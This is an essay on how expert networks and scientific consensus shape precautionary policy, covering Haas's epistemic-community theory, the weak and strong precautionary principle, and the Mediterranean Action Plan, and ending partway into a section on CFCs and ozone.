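# Epistemic Communities and Scientific Consensus as Drivers of Precautionary Policy

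## What do epistemic community, consensus and precaution mean?

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments sometimes act together against dangers that few politicians understand, such as marine pollution or the loss of stratospheric ozone. Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a stated claim. Precautionary policy is action to limit a possible serious harm before anyone has established the harm or its cause.

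Officials have to make decisions about technical dangers that they cannot judge for themselves, often before the evidence is complete. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) showed how widely this work had spread. Around 1950 the world had 70 independent countries with some 850 ministries between them. By 1975 it had 140 countries and 2,500 ministries, and between 1972 and 1982 the governments of 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources. The agencies hired specialists, but fewer than one in ten of the ministers who served between 1945 and 1981 had a specialist background.

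On Haas's account, policymakers need someone to describe a physical or social process and say what will follow if it continues, rather than raw data or a guess at what another government intends. Judges can need the same help. In November 2024, the International Court of Justice met privately with nine climate scientists from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to understand the science before giving an opinion on what states owe one another over the climate, as Carbon Brief reported in *ICJ*. For artificial intelligence, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), written with about a hundred experts, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Government Transformation, in *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, explained that a government may expose its citizens to harm if it acts too slowly, and may design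 its rules badly if it acts without technical understanding.

### Epistemic communities

Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a particular domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. They may come from several disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They have in common:

1. normative and principled beliefs, which give them a reason, based on values, for acting at all;
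2. causal beliefs, which they draw from their analysis of what produces the problems in their domain, and from which they work out how a policy could lead to the outcome they want;
3. notions of validity, meaning criteria internal to the group for weighing and accepting knowledge;
4. a common policy enterprise, that is, a set of practices that they bring to a set of problems, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

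Many groups have some of these features. Economists as a whole are a profession with shared training and methods, while Keynesian economists who press governments to adopt a particular set of projects may be an epistemic community. Haas distinguished epistemic communities from other groups using a chart of two grids. One crosses principled beliefs with causal beliefs, and the other crosses interests with the state of the group's knowledge. The two grids combine as follows.

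| Group | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Interests | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Shared | Agreed |
| Interest groups and social movements | Shared | Not shared | Shared | Disputed or absent |
| Disciplines and professions | Not shared | Shared | Not shared | Agreed |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | Not shared | Not shared | Shared | Disputed or absent |
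| Legislators and bureaucratic agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent |

In the politics of whaling, for instance, the cetologists (scientists who study whales) formed an epistemic community, while the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group and the environmentalists a lobbying coalition. Bureaucracies work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community may take posts in a bureaucracy and use its leverage, which is one of the steps by which experts gain influence, but they do so to advance a policy they already believed in. Real groups fit these categories less neatly. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argued that epistemic communities vary in influence rather than simply existing or not, and she expected the more cohesive ones to have more of it.

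Haas also offered a behavioural test. If members of an epistemic community met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, they would withdraw from the policy debate, because their policy rests on those beliefs, whereas an interest group would not. The test is hard to apply because it requires a serious anomaly, and the members themselves judge whether an anomaly is serious enough. Haas's examples of scientific integrity involve people holding out against others rather than abandoning a causal belief of their own. He mentioned corporate atmospheric scientists who stuck to their beliefs against their company's immediate economic needs, and a US Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, who personally opposed abortion but resisted pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. Haas also observed that the ties within a community inhibit members from recanting beliefs they share with their colleagues.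 If so, withdrawals will be rarer than the test implies.

Experts who pass the test may still be wrong. Haas stated that epistemic communities supply agreed knowledge, which is not necessarily true. Knowledge in his sense is "only accepted belief, not correct belief", though he thought that experts who keep testing one another's conclusions may reach more accurate ones in time. Outsiders may accept that a community has standards of validity and still be unable to apply them, which leaves officials relying on a procedure they cannot audit. Agreed knowledge also need not favour action. When governments tried to arrange international commodity markets, the consensus that emerged was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

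The term is older than this definition and once had a broader meaning. The sociologist Burkart Holzner used it in 1968, according to Cross, and Ernst Haas, Peter Haas's father, brought the concept into international relations. Ernst Haas's student John Ruggie (1975), in *International responses to technology*, built on the philosopher Michel Foucault's notion of an *episteme*, a dominant way of seeing social reality. For Ruggie, an epistemic community consists of the roles that grow up around such an outlook. It can come from bureaucratic position or technocratic training as well as from a shared scientific outlook. He even included the people who represent states abroad, who follow unwritten rules to avoid collective arrangements where they can and to favour immediate interests over future ones.

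Peter Haas used the term more concretely, for a fairly small set of identifiable people who meet all four conditions. His usage is better for studying what expert agreement does to policy, because we cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of habit if the category includes diplomats, bureaucrats and whole disciplines. Ruggie did report one finding that any account of expert influence must accommodate. Scientific and technological ideas shaped international arrangements as long as an issue stayed at a low level of political concern, but once higher levels of government took an interest, they tended to redefine the issue in traditional terms.

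### Agreement about what?

A statement that "scientists agree" about a danger may mean that they agree the danger is possible, that they agree on its causal mechanism (the chain of steps by which an activity produces the harm) and on how large the harm will be, or that they agree on the remedy. Scientists can agree that harm is possible long before they agree on its mechanism, size or remedy, if they ever do.

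Suppose water companies have begun to spray a new sealant inside old mains. Rats on large doses develop kidney damage, and when the health ministry polls 200 toxicologists, 190 accept that the sealant could damage people's kidneys. When the ministry asks those 190 how, 80 say they think the sealant leaches into the water. Another 70 think it is harmless until chlorine in the supply breaks it down into something toxic. The remaining 40 suspect that rats are unusually sensitive, and expect few people to fall ill. Their forecasts range from a dozen cases a year to 20,000. The toxicologists who blame leaching want the companies to strip the sealant out, those who blame the chlorine would keep the sealant and change the disinfectant, and the other 40 would only monitor people on the treated supply.

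The ministry can truthfully announce a 95 per cent consensus that the sealant may be harmful. A campaigner who cites that figure to support stripping the mains is misusing it, since only 80 of the 200 recommend that. A manufacturer who cites the dispute over chlorine to question whether there is any danger is misusing the dispute. In Haas's terms, the 190 are not an epistemic community, because they share neither a causal belief about the sealant nor a policy. The 80 who blame leaching might be one, and the 70 who blame chlorine might be a rival one.

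Experts can agree on a practical step before they settle the mechanism. All 190 might support a pause in new spraying while someone runs the obvious experiments, each for their own reasons. But experts can also agree on a danger and still disagree about the remedy. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. Some scientists think that adding iron acetate will save it, others that it will recover unaided, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. They all accept that the iron acetate will harm land animals that drink the water. Hansson thought the precautionary choice was to leave the lake alone, contrary to many people's first instinct, because treatment could produce the worst outcome, a dead lake and sick animals.

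### Precaution, weak and strong

The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). States agreed to apply a precautionary approach widely, each according to its capabilities. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. *ICJ advisory opinion*, an article on Earth.org, reports that the International Court of Justice counted the precautionary approach among the guiding principles of the applicable law in its climate opinion of July 2025.

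Principle 15 rules out only the argument that the science is unfinished. A minister may still argue that the damage would be slight and reversible, or that a proposed measure costs too much for what it achieves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one interpretation in which the principle governs which arguments are admissible and does not prescribe any action.

On the weak reading of precaution, uncertainty is no excuse for delay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considered this a truism, though a useful one. He cited a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take economically costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain. He thought the remaining task was to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence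 might justify a duty to disclose the risk to the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation.

The strong reading puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Its usual source is the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, which came out of a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in January 1998. The statement drops the restriction to serious or irreversible damage and says that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof "rather than the public". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means the proponent has to show safety up to some threshold, where previously an opponent had to show harm up to some threshold. Critics sometimes take it to require proof that a product is absolutely safe, which no firm could provide, but the encyclopedia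 treats that as a misconception.

Much then depends on the threshold and on what happens to a firm that misses it. Sunstein borrowed a scale of four versions of the precautionary principle from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. In the mildest, which matches the weak reading, scientific uncertainty does not preclude regulation. In the second, regulators add a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The last two shift the burden of proof to the defenders of an activity that might do substantial harm. If they cannot show that it presents no appreciable risk, regulators require the best available technology in the third version and prohibit the activity in the fourth.

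A divided field has different policy consequences under the two readings. Under the weak reading, the ministry cannot wait for certainty, because the toxicologists agree that the sealant could do harm, but it must still find a measure worth its cost. Principle 15 does not supply an action threshold, which is how probable the harm must be before a measure is worth its cost. Under the strong reading, the disagreement over leaching and chlorine counts against the manufacturer, who must resolve enough of it to show that the product is acceptably safe.

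Sunstein rejected the strong reading because every option, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a regulator who took the rule seriously could neither permit an activity nor ban it. If the unsealed mains shed lead, for example, banning the sealant would let lead into the water, and a new disinfectant would bring its own hazards. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), Sachs defended the strong reading, partly because it makes clear to firms that they must research the risks of what they sell. A manufacturer whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may indeed prefer not to investigate. This is a good argument for making the manufacturer pay for the experiments, but the ministry still has to weigh the risks of the sealant against those of the lead while it waits for the results.

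## How do expert networks change what governments do?

Haas argues that expert advice changes policy through uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Officials who do not understand a problem turn to experts, who explain what is happening and what the officials stand to lose. The experts' view then becomes part of the routines of ministries and international secretariats. This process can stop at any point, as when a health ministry asks toxicologists about a suspect sealant and then ignores their advice. Haas himself identified many of the reasons it can stop.

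### From a shock to a lasting policy

Haas described two kinds of uncertainty: a government's success may depend on what other governments choose, or its actions may have many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. In ordinary times officials rely on power or habit, backing their allies or applying the usual procedure. After a shock they may not know who their allies are or which strategy will keep them in office, and the usual procedure may have stopped working. Haas thought officials often need a crisis to see how little they understand, though a scientific finding that reaches the news can also be the shock. A ministry might consult its toxicologists after a cluster of kidney disease in one town, or after a widely reported study of rats.

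Leaders also sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and to share the blame if it goes wrong. They may use figures on how serious a danger is to defend waiting and watching, which leaves the responsibility to their successors. Haas added that experts consulted for political reasons sometimes move policy towards goals the leaders never had in mind. Cross doubted that shocks matter so much, because uncertainty is nearly constant in international politics. She argued that officials may be more likely to consult experts after a crisis, but that the experts are not necessarily more likely to persuade them. A group may need to establish its reputation before a crisis if officials are to listen to it during one.

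Experts who have officials' attention can explain causes, show how one problem affects another, draft a policy, and help a state work out its interests. The claim about interests is the boldest, because many theories of international relations assume that a state already knows them. For example, a ministry might regard a sealant as a domestic matter until toxicologists find its residue in a river flowing from a neighbouring country. The government then has an interest in how that country uses the sealant.

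Cross recounts a real example, trade in services, from a study by William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis. Governments did not at first describe services as trade, and they thought opening them to foreign competition was risky. A network of specialists persuaded them that the public would gain, and services entered the negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The specialists' influence waned once governments had accepted the idea.

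Experts also affect a decision by drawing up the options. Haas took from Herbert Simon, a theorist of organisations, the idea that officials "satisfice", or stop searching when they find an option that is good enough. A minister who works this way still makes the choice, but seldom considers options the experts left out.

Experts find it much harder to influence governments when they disagree. Haas observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments tend to settle the issue on its political merits. Dunlop (2011) gave two examples in *Epistemic Communities*, a survey of two decades of research. In South Africa, according to the political scientist Jeremy Youde, a "counter-epistemic community" offered a rival understanding of AIDS and a radically different policy. In Dunlop's own studies of growth hormones for livestock, expert groups in Europe and the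 United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and governments used them to justify different policies. Even when experts agree, states can react differently to the consensus, and Haas cited many examples of this, including research on pesticides.

An official who believes a report and drafts the regulations will apply it every week, whereas a minister can forget it. Haas therefore thought that agreed knowledge affects policy only if the people who hold it gain bureaucratic power, usually through posts in advisory and regulatory bodies. Other officials have reasons to keep these experts out. Earlier studies had found that foreign ministries resisted technical ministries that moved into their areas of responsibility, and that governments became less willing to coordinate as they noticed the political drawbacks. Studies of American regulation had found that scientists had at best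 a slight and brief influence.

Experts' ideas spread between countries through conferences, journals and joint research, and through governments they have already persuaded. Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, traced the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles partly to a group of American arms control specialists. Nobody could test the specialists' theory because it concerned hypothetical nuclear wars, but policymakers treated it as proven. If Adler was right, experts can persuade governments to act against a catastrophe that has never happened, provided the governments accept their authority.

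International power limits how far such ideas spread. John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who helped plan the economic order after World War II. Haas concluded from the study that expert agreement had been possible only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. He also admitted that nobody had explained how experts persuade a state to accept a causal claim that conflicts with how it sees its own interests.

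Once an institution has adopted an idea, cooperation may outlast the balance of power that produced it, but bad ideas can last in the same way. For example, when Norway began to regulate offshore oil rigs in the 1970s, the responsible ministry reused its safety rules for oil tankers. Haas took this example from research on how institutions hold on to inherited preferences, and noted that organisations rarely reconsider past choices without a crisis.

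Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, recast the sequence as a form of evolution with four stages:

1. innovation, in which experts produce a new way of understanding a problem and a policy to match;
2. diffusion, in which their network carries it to other countries;
3. selection, in which governments adopt some goals and leave others;
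4. persistence, in which the institutions that the experts helped to create keep the idea in use.

Adler and Haas's main addition is selection, the political process through which governments choose policies. They called experts catalysts in this process but left the choice itself to politics. They also thought that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts devise, so their version of the theory relies on state power as well as scientific persuasion.

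### Testing the claim

Haas called his method for studying an expert community's influence "straightforward but painstaking". Researchers first identify the community's members, who may, for example, appear repeatedly on delegation lists, draft background reports or brief diplomats. They reconstruct the members' beliefs from early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews. This is easier when the experts use mathematical models, because researchers can check whether the main variables and equations agree. They then trace what the members did and whom they influenced, identify credible alternatives that were ruled out as a result, and consider other explanations for the government's decision. Finally, they compare countries and organisations where the community was active with those where it was not, and the years when it was active with the years before and after.

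It is hard to tell from comparisons whether experts changed a policy. Suppose two countries use the same sealant in their water mains, but only one appoints toxicologists who blame an outbreak of illness on leaching from it. That country strips the sealant from its mains, and the other does nothing. The first country may have appointed the toxicologists because it already meant to act. Comparing its policy before and after the appointment has a similar problem, because the outbreak that led to the appointment would also have frightened voters. The details of the policy are probably the best evidence. Public alarm could explain why the government did something about the water, but hardly why it stripped the mains and left the disinfectant alone. If only the toxicologists held the theory behind that choice, they are its most likely source.

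Dunlop counted 638 works, across 54 disciplines, that cited Haas's article, and reported that they rarely identified a community by its four kinds of shared belief. Most used the term loosely for any experts who advise on policy. She also thought that researchers should look first at what officials learn from experts, because experts usually affect policy only indirectly. This is fair to the experts, but it isn't enough for studying precaution, because a government can learn a great deal about a danger and still do nothing about it.

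### When officials listen

In a 2004 article, *When Does Power Listen to Truth?*, Haas shifted his focus from the experts to the quality of the knowledge they offer. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* (Hughes, 2024) describes his aim as finding "usable knowledge", which is accurate and which politicians can act on. Writers on scientific advice usually name three conditions for advice to be usable. It is credible if officials have good reason to believe it, legitimate if those concerned accept the process behind it as fair, and relevant if it bears on a decision somebody has to make. Haas particularly emphasized independence, arguing that institutions must protect scientists from political interference while they work out what they know.

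Independence from governments can make a scientific assessment less relevant, and sometimes less legitimate. Haas complained that governments had kept the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change "on a tight leash", partly because member governments elect its chair. But Hughes reports that the US Department of Energy had criticised an earlier, scientist-led assessment because government officials had taken no part in it. Involving officials in a report may make them trust it more but outsiders trust it less. Haas's conditions do not specify how much of one group's trust to give up for the other's.

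### Allies, failures and control

James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, objected in the same 1992 journal issue that experts need allies. In Dunlop's summary, people who share a scientific view and a policy start as a "natural coalition" and must bargain with others to form a "winning coalition". The toxicologists might get the mains stripped because pipe-fitters wanted the work and the opposition wanted a scandal. Haas can accept much of this because experts also build coalitions in his account. Sebenius's account better explains why a proposal wins, while Haas's better explains where it came from. The two would conflict if the experts gave up parts of their causal theory to keep their allies. Dunlop noted that researchers had not yet established which of a community's beliefs are most likely to change when it allies with interest groups.

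Cross objected that most studies since 1992 had examined a single case, usually one involving scientists or economists, and that researchers cannot learn what success requires by testing a theory mainly on successes. She wanted researchers to compare strong and weak communities, including those of diplomats, judges and generals. To measure cohesion, which she linked to influence, she proposed looking at how a group selects and trains its members, the frequency and quality of their meetings, and how far they share professional norms and a common culture. She found, for instance, that when senior military officials in the European Union receive firm instructions from their governments that contradict a consensus among their colleagues, they often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

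In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2015) later studied high-level experts at the European Defence Agency and the EU Intelligence Analysis Centre who had not formed epistemic communities. She concluded that such a community needs a suitable institutional setting and a suitable kind of profession to emerge.

Cross argues convincingly for looking beyond scientists, since governments plainly rely on other kinds of expertise. She also expected close social ties to help a group overcome substantive disagreements and so persuade outsiders more easily. If so, a ministry will find expert consensus harder to interpret, because toxicologists who agree about a sealant do so partly because of the evidence and partly because they get on well.

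A community can also form and agree but fail to influence policy. The health policy scholar Olga Löblová examined this possibility in *When Epistemic Communities Fail* (2017). In *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, Löblová (2018) observed that public health specialists often think of influence as transferring their knowledge to the government. When the government ignores them, they tend to blame themselves for explaining the matter badly. Haas's own sequence suggests that even a clear explanation may achieve nothing if the minister feels no uncertainty, has already promised something else, or employs nobody who shares the experts' view. Researchers therefore cannot treat the existence of a united community as evidence that it had influence.

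Dunlop objected that Haas's early cases portrayed officials as lacking knowledge and experts as filling the gap, which she called a "deficit model". She proposed asking separately who controls the ends of a policy and who controls the means, by which she meant the knowledge that goes into it. Experts control both in the cases that first inspired the theory, but in others officials control the ends. For example, the Delors Committee, a group of monetary experts, worked out how to achieve a European monetary union that political leaders already wanted. When officials control both, they may want little from experts except their endorsement.

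She also distinguished communities that form among researchers from those that officials assemble. A ministry that wanted to keep the sealant could fill its advisory panel from the 40 toxicologists who suspect that rats are unusually sensitive, and then announce that its experts agreed. But officials can lose their initial control. In Dunlop's hormone research, European Commission officials at first used their experts strategically but later came to share their outlook, much as Haas had said could happen.

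### Science and political order

The objections so far concern how much the experts' knowledge achieves, not the knowledge itself. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, challenged the idea that knowledge forms first and reaches politics afterwards. She used the term co-production for the alternative, in which people's understanding of nature and their ways of organising society develop together. As Hughes explains it, people often have the tools and concepts to recognise a new natural phenomenon before they discover it. Institutions already prefer certain kinds of expertise and methods of inquiry, and these preferences affect which problems they can see.

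Hughes cites several studies that support this. Karen Litfin, writing about ozone, emphasized the role of "knowledge brokers", who translate research for policymakers and can add their own interpretation. Peter Newell found that political pressure led scientists to censor themselves when they compiled climate assessments. Steven Bernstein found that the climate panel's working group on reducing emissions took on more economists and paid more attention to cost-effectiveness from its second assessment onwards. The panel made this change to be more useful to governments, not in response to a scientific advance.

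Haas partly anticipated this challenge. He granted that social conditions affect technical advice, but denied that they affect every discipline equally or that the distortion must be permanent. A survey of nuclear scientists that Dunlop cites gives some support to both sides. The scientists' policy preferences varied with their politics and their country, which is a serious problem for a theory in which experts agree on policy. But this does not show that their findings about physics varied in the same way.

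The objection refutes the view that scientists simply tell governments what to do. Researchers can still use Haas's method to trace whether experts influenced officials or officials influenced experts in a particular case, as long as they study where the experts' beliefs came from as well as what effects they had. Officials also need to consider how a consensus formed when they weigh it. If the ministry had spent ten years funding research on leaching and none on chlorine, the agreement of the 80 toxicologists who blame leaching would be weaker evidence than it appears.

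## What did scientists achieve in the Mediterranean?

Haas developed much of his theory by studying the Mediterranean, where governments that were often on bad terms agreed in the 1970s to act together against pollution. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989) and the book *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990), he gave much of the credit to a network of experts with an ecological outlook. He thought these experts had helped bring about the agreement and had then moved their own governments towards stronger policies. Later researchers have accepted the experts' role in the agreement more readily than their influence on national policies, and have struggled to find evidence that the agreement made the sea cleaner.

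### From tankers to the land

When Mediterranean officials began to worry about pollution in the late 1960s, they knew little about its extent or sources. Tankers seemed to be the obvious source of the oil, since many crossed the sea and tar balls were turning up on beaches. Debris, sewage and bad smells were also obvious to anyone on the coast, but the political scientist Gabriela Kütting noted in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* that scientists had not agreed where this pollution came from or what to do about it.

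Sofia Frantzi (2007), drawing on Haas's book, reports in *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* that scientists then identified many other pollutants at a series of meetings and conferences and concluded that the most important sources were on land. The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization drafted a treaty in 1974. Later that year the governments turned instead to the new United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), whose staff developed a much broader plan with the help of forty marine experts.

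Governments adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan in 1975. It combined joint research, treaties and long-term planning for the coasts, and UNEP paid for most of it at first. In 1976 they signed its legal part, the Barcelona Convention. The signatories included Egypt and Israel, which were still formally at war. The convention listed the kinds of pollution that governments should tackle, and left the rules to separate protocols.

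The first two protocols, signed at the same time, still reflected the early concern with ships. Under one, governments had to ban the dumping of certain wastes from ships and aircraft and require permits for others. Under the other, they had to warn one another of oil spills and help clean them up. Kütting pointed out that neither dealt with the oil that tankers routinely released while loading and unloading, although oil had worried the plan's designers most. A global treaty on pollution from ships restricted these discharges, but some Mediterranean states had not joined it.

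Pollution from the land was a harder subject, because any controls would fall on each country's own factories, farms and sewage works. Governments signed a protocol in 1980 that came into force in 1983. It covers pollution from outfalls, rivers, runoff and the air, and lists substances for governments to ban or strictly limit, including heavy metals and radioactive materials. But it contains no emission limits, and governments promised only to adopt guidelines and standards gradually.

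The governments had needed very little scientific agreement to get this far. In 1975 they only had to accept that the sea was polluted and that they should study it together. By 1980 they also accepted that much of the pollution came from land. The protocol left open how much mercury a particular factory could safely discharge.

### What the monitoring programme changed

The plan's joint research and monitoring programme, MED POL, began with seven pilot projects. Many countries, especially in the south, had few marine scientists and little equipment, and the laboratories that did measure pollution used different methods. Each government named research centres to take part. UNEP and other UN agencies trained the centres' staff, sent most of the resources to the countries with the greatest need, and worked to standardise the measurements.

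By 1976 the programme had 13 projects, but by Haas's count researchers completed only two. The unfinished work included studies of how pollutants behave in the open sea, settle in sediment and travel through the air, as well as a model of the sea as a whole. Haas blamed France, a major funder of MED POL, for blocking money for studies that might undercut its position in the talks on the land-based protocol, where governments were arguing over which pollutants and pathways to cover. A government can therefore bias expert advice without censoring any scientist, by refusing to pay for inconvenient studies.

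So few projects were completed that their findings can hardly have been the main reason for the 1980 protocol. The programme probably mattered more for the position it gave scientists. People who had worked in poorly equipped laboratories now had instruments, an official task and colleagues abroad doing the same work. This fits Haas's explanation that the plan "altered the balance of power within the Mediterranean governments" by strengthening a group of experts. Mediterranean governments agreed to cooperate while much of the expertise was still missing, and their cooperation helped to create it. This complicates the usual picture, in which experts agree first and then persuade governments.

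### Ecologists and their allies

Haas counted only the scientists with an ecological outlook as members of the epistemic community. They thought governments should treat the sea, its coasts and the industries behind them as one system, and should control many pollutants from many sources. Other marine scientists allied with them without sharing all their beliefs. A chemist, for example, might welcome a better instrument from UNEP for measuring mercury in fish without having a view on how the government should plan its coast.

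A small group of ecologists supplied the policy. The wider body of marine scientists did not all share the ecologists' beliefs, but they supported research that each of them wanted for their own reasons. The case therefore does not suggest that experts need a broad consensus on causes and remedies before governments will cooperate. The community's success looks rather more like the coalition-building that Sebenius described, though the ecologists still provided the design.

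### Algeria and Egypt

Haas's main evidence that experts changed national policy came from comparing countries. Governments became more involved in the plan and adopted stronger pollution controls where ecologically minded experts gained posts in the ministries than where such experts remained weak.

Algeria, which was building heavy industry along its coast, stayed out of the Barcelona Convention for five years. Haas linked its later change of policy to the rise of ecologically minded experts within the administration. Algeria joined the convention in February 1981, passed its first general environmental law in February 1983, and joined the protocol on land-based pollution that May.

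Egypt signed the convention in 1976 and ratified it in 1978, but it had no national environmental agency until 1982. The agency gave experts who shared the ecological outlook a place in government from which to press for controls. Egypt joined the protocol on land-based pollution in May 1983, the same month as Algeria.

The sequence fits Haas's account, but it has other possible explanations. Both countries had recently changed president. Chadli Bendjedid took office in Algeria in 1979 and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt in 1981, and a new leader may bring in both new officials and new policies. The two governments also had very different histories but joined the protocol within weeks of each other, so something outside both countries, perhaps encouragement from the plan's secretariat, may have affected the timing. Joining also committed them to little, since the protocol set no emission limits. Egypt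 did not pass a general environmental law until 1994.

A more convincing test would require evidence of what each ministry did with its new experts' advice: which discharges it restricted, which factories it made change, and whether anyone else in the government had wanted those measures. The available dates show only that, in both Algeria and Egypt, expert posts and stronger commitments came at about the same time. Haas's explanation is plausible for both countries and accounts for the direction of the change as well as its timing, but two cases cannot rule out the alternatives.

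### Power, aid and borrowed rules

Haas considered other explanations for the plan as a whole. Realists, who explain cooperation by the distribution of power among states, would attribute it to the leadership of France, the strongest state in the region. On that account, the plan should have covered mainly the pollutants that concerned France, and support for it should have faded as French dominance declined. Instead, support grew in both France and weaker states. A second theory predicted that the industrial countries of the north would impose their preferences on the south, but Haas found that the negotiations produced a compromise that reflected the preferences of both.

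The land-based protocol gives some further evidence against the French explanation, because French power explains the gaps in the research better than it explains the scope of the treaty. Negotiators included pollution carried by rivers and through the air, even though France had blocked the study of atmospheric pathways. France did not lose entirely, since the protocol left the conditions for airborne pollution to a later annex, but a plan that served only French interests would presumably not have mentioned airborne pollution at all.

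Aid is a stronger rival explanation for why governments signed. Jon Birger Skjærseth (2002), in *The effectiveness of the Mediterranean Action Plan*, argued that their motives were mixed. In Frantzi's summary, poorer countries could get training and monitoring equipment, largely at UNEP's expense until 1979, and countries with a history of conflict had a chance to build diplomatic ties. Governments could have signed for either reason, whatever they believed about pollution.

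Algeria joined after UNEP had stopped carrying most of the cost and governments had begun paying into a common fund, which suggests that free equipment was not the only attraction. But governments paid according to their wealth, and the programme kept helping the poorer ones, so aid may still have been part of the appeal. This also fits Haas's account, in which the ecologists won over the marine scientists partly with research money. Equipment may explain why many laboratories and governments took part, while the ecologists' ideas may explain why the plan extended so far beyond oil.

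Kütting raised a different difficulty, the origin of the rules. She observed that the negotiators had based the land-based protocol's list of substances on European Community law and similar regulations for the north-east Atlantic, and she thought most of the plan's science-related policies were borrowed in this way. The details of the policy therefore suggest that regulators in western Europe partly shaped it. Haas could reply that experts spread ideas by borrowing as well as by inventing, and that somebody still had to persuade Algeria and Egypt to accept a list written for richer countries. Both points are fair, but on this account MED POL's own findings played only a small part.

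### Did the sea become cleaner?

Kütting distinguished an agreement's institutional effectiveness (how well it works and whether it changes its members' behaviour) from its environmental effectiveness (whether it prevents or repairs damage to nature). She granted that the plan had kept cooperation alive in a divided region, but thought it had failed environmentally. Scientists in MED POL's second phase completed research and published reports, but governments did not act on them. In 1985 the governments adopted ten priority targets for reducing discharges over the following decade, but never wrote them into the treaties.

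Skjærseth was also sceptical, though he called the plan a political success. Its goals were vague, its budget was small for its ambitions, and governments reported poorly on what they had done, so he could not tell whether polluters had changed their behaviour. Miles (2002) compared fourteen international arrangements in *Environmental regime effectiveness confronting theory with evidence*, the book that contains Skjærseth's chapter, and classed the Mediterranean plan as ineffective and the ozone treaties as effective.

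Governments eventually tightened the arrangements. In 1995 they amended the convention to include the precautionary principle, though the amended version came into force only in 2004. In 1997 they adopted a programme with more specific emission limits and deadlines for pollution from land, 17 years after signing the protocol on the subject. In *What determines the institutional performance of environmental regimes?* (2008), Frantzi concluded that the plan had succeeded when governments created it but that its institutions were by then performing inadequately.

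Many Mediterranean cities have built sewage treatment plants since 1980. Frantzi thought it quite likely, however, that some of this would have happened anyway, and the European Union's Mediterranean members passed much of their environmental legislation because EU law required it. In 2012, 37 per cent of coastal settlements still had inadequate sewage treatment or none.

The plan could have brought environmental benefits without binding international limits, because ministries can restrict discharges on their own, and Haas argued that the plan had changed ministries. Kütting therefore went too far in sometimes treating the lack of binding limits as if it showed that there was no benefit. But the evidence for a benefit is also weak. By one common estimate, the Mediterranean takes roughly 80 years to renew its water, so long-lived pollutants may remain well after their sources have closed.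 Natural variation and changes in industry also affect pollution measurements.

The latest official assessment, the *2023 Mediterranean Quality Status Report*, assesses whether the sea and coast have reached "good environmental status". According to UNEP, it relies largely on data that the governments supply. The governments took note of the report and endorsed a provisional version of its executive summary. Such assessments can more readily show which waters are polluted now than what the plan has achieved since 1975, because hardly anyone in the region was taking comparable measurements before the plan began.

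## How much was known about CFCs when governments limited them?

Governments had far more success with the ozone layer than with the Mediterranean. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, they agreed to halve their use of CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), and they have since phased out almost all of it. They agreed to this before scientists had proved the danger. In 1987 scientists could not show that the ozone layer had thinned around the world, or explain the hole that had opened over Antarctica. But they largely agreed on the chemistry by which CFCs would destroy ozone, and on roughly what would happen if factories kept making more of them.

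### How chlorine destroys ozone

Chemists developed CFCs in the 1930s. CFCs were cheap, stable, nontoxic and nonflammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and electronics. Richard Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator on ozone, told a US Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that CFCs had passed all the usual industrial tests, but that nobody had considered what they might do thirty miles above the ground.

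Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, between roughly 12 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause skin cancer and cataracts.

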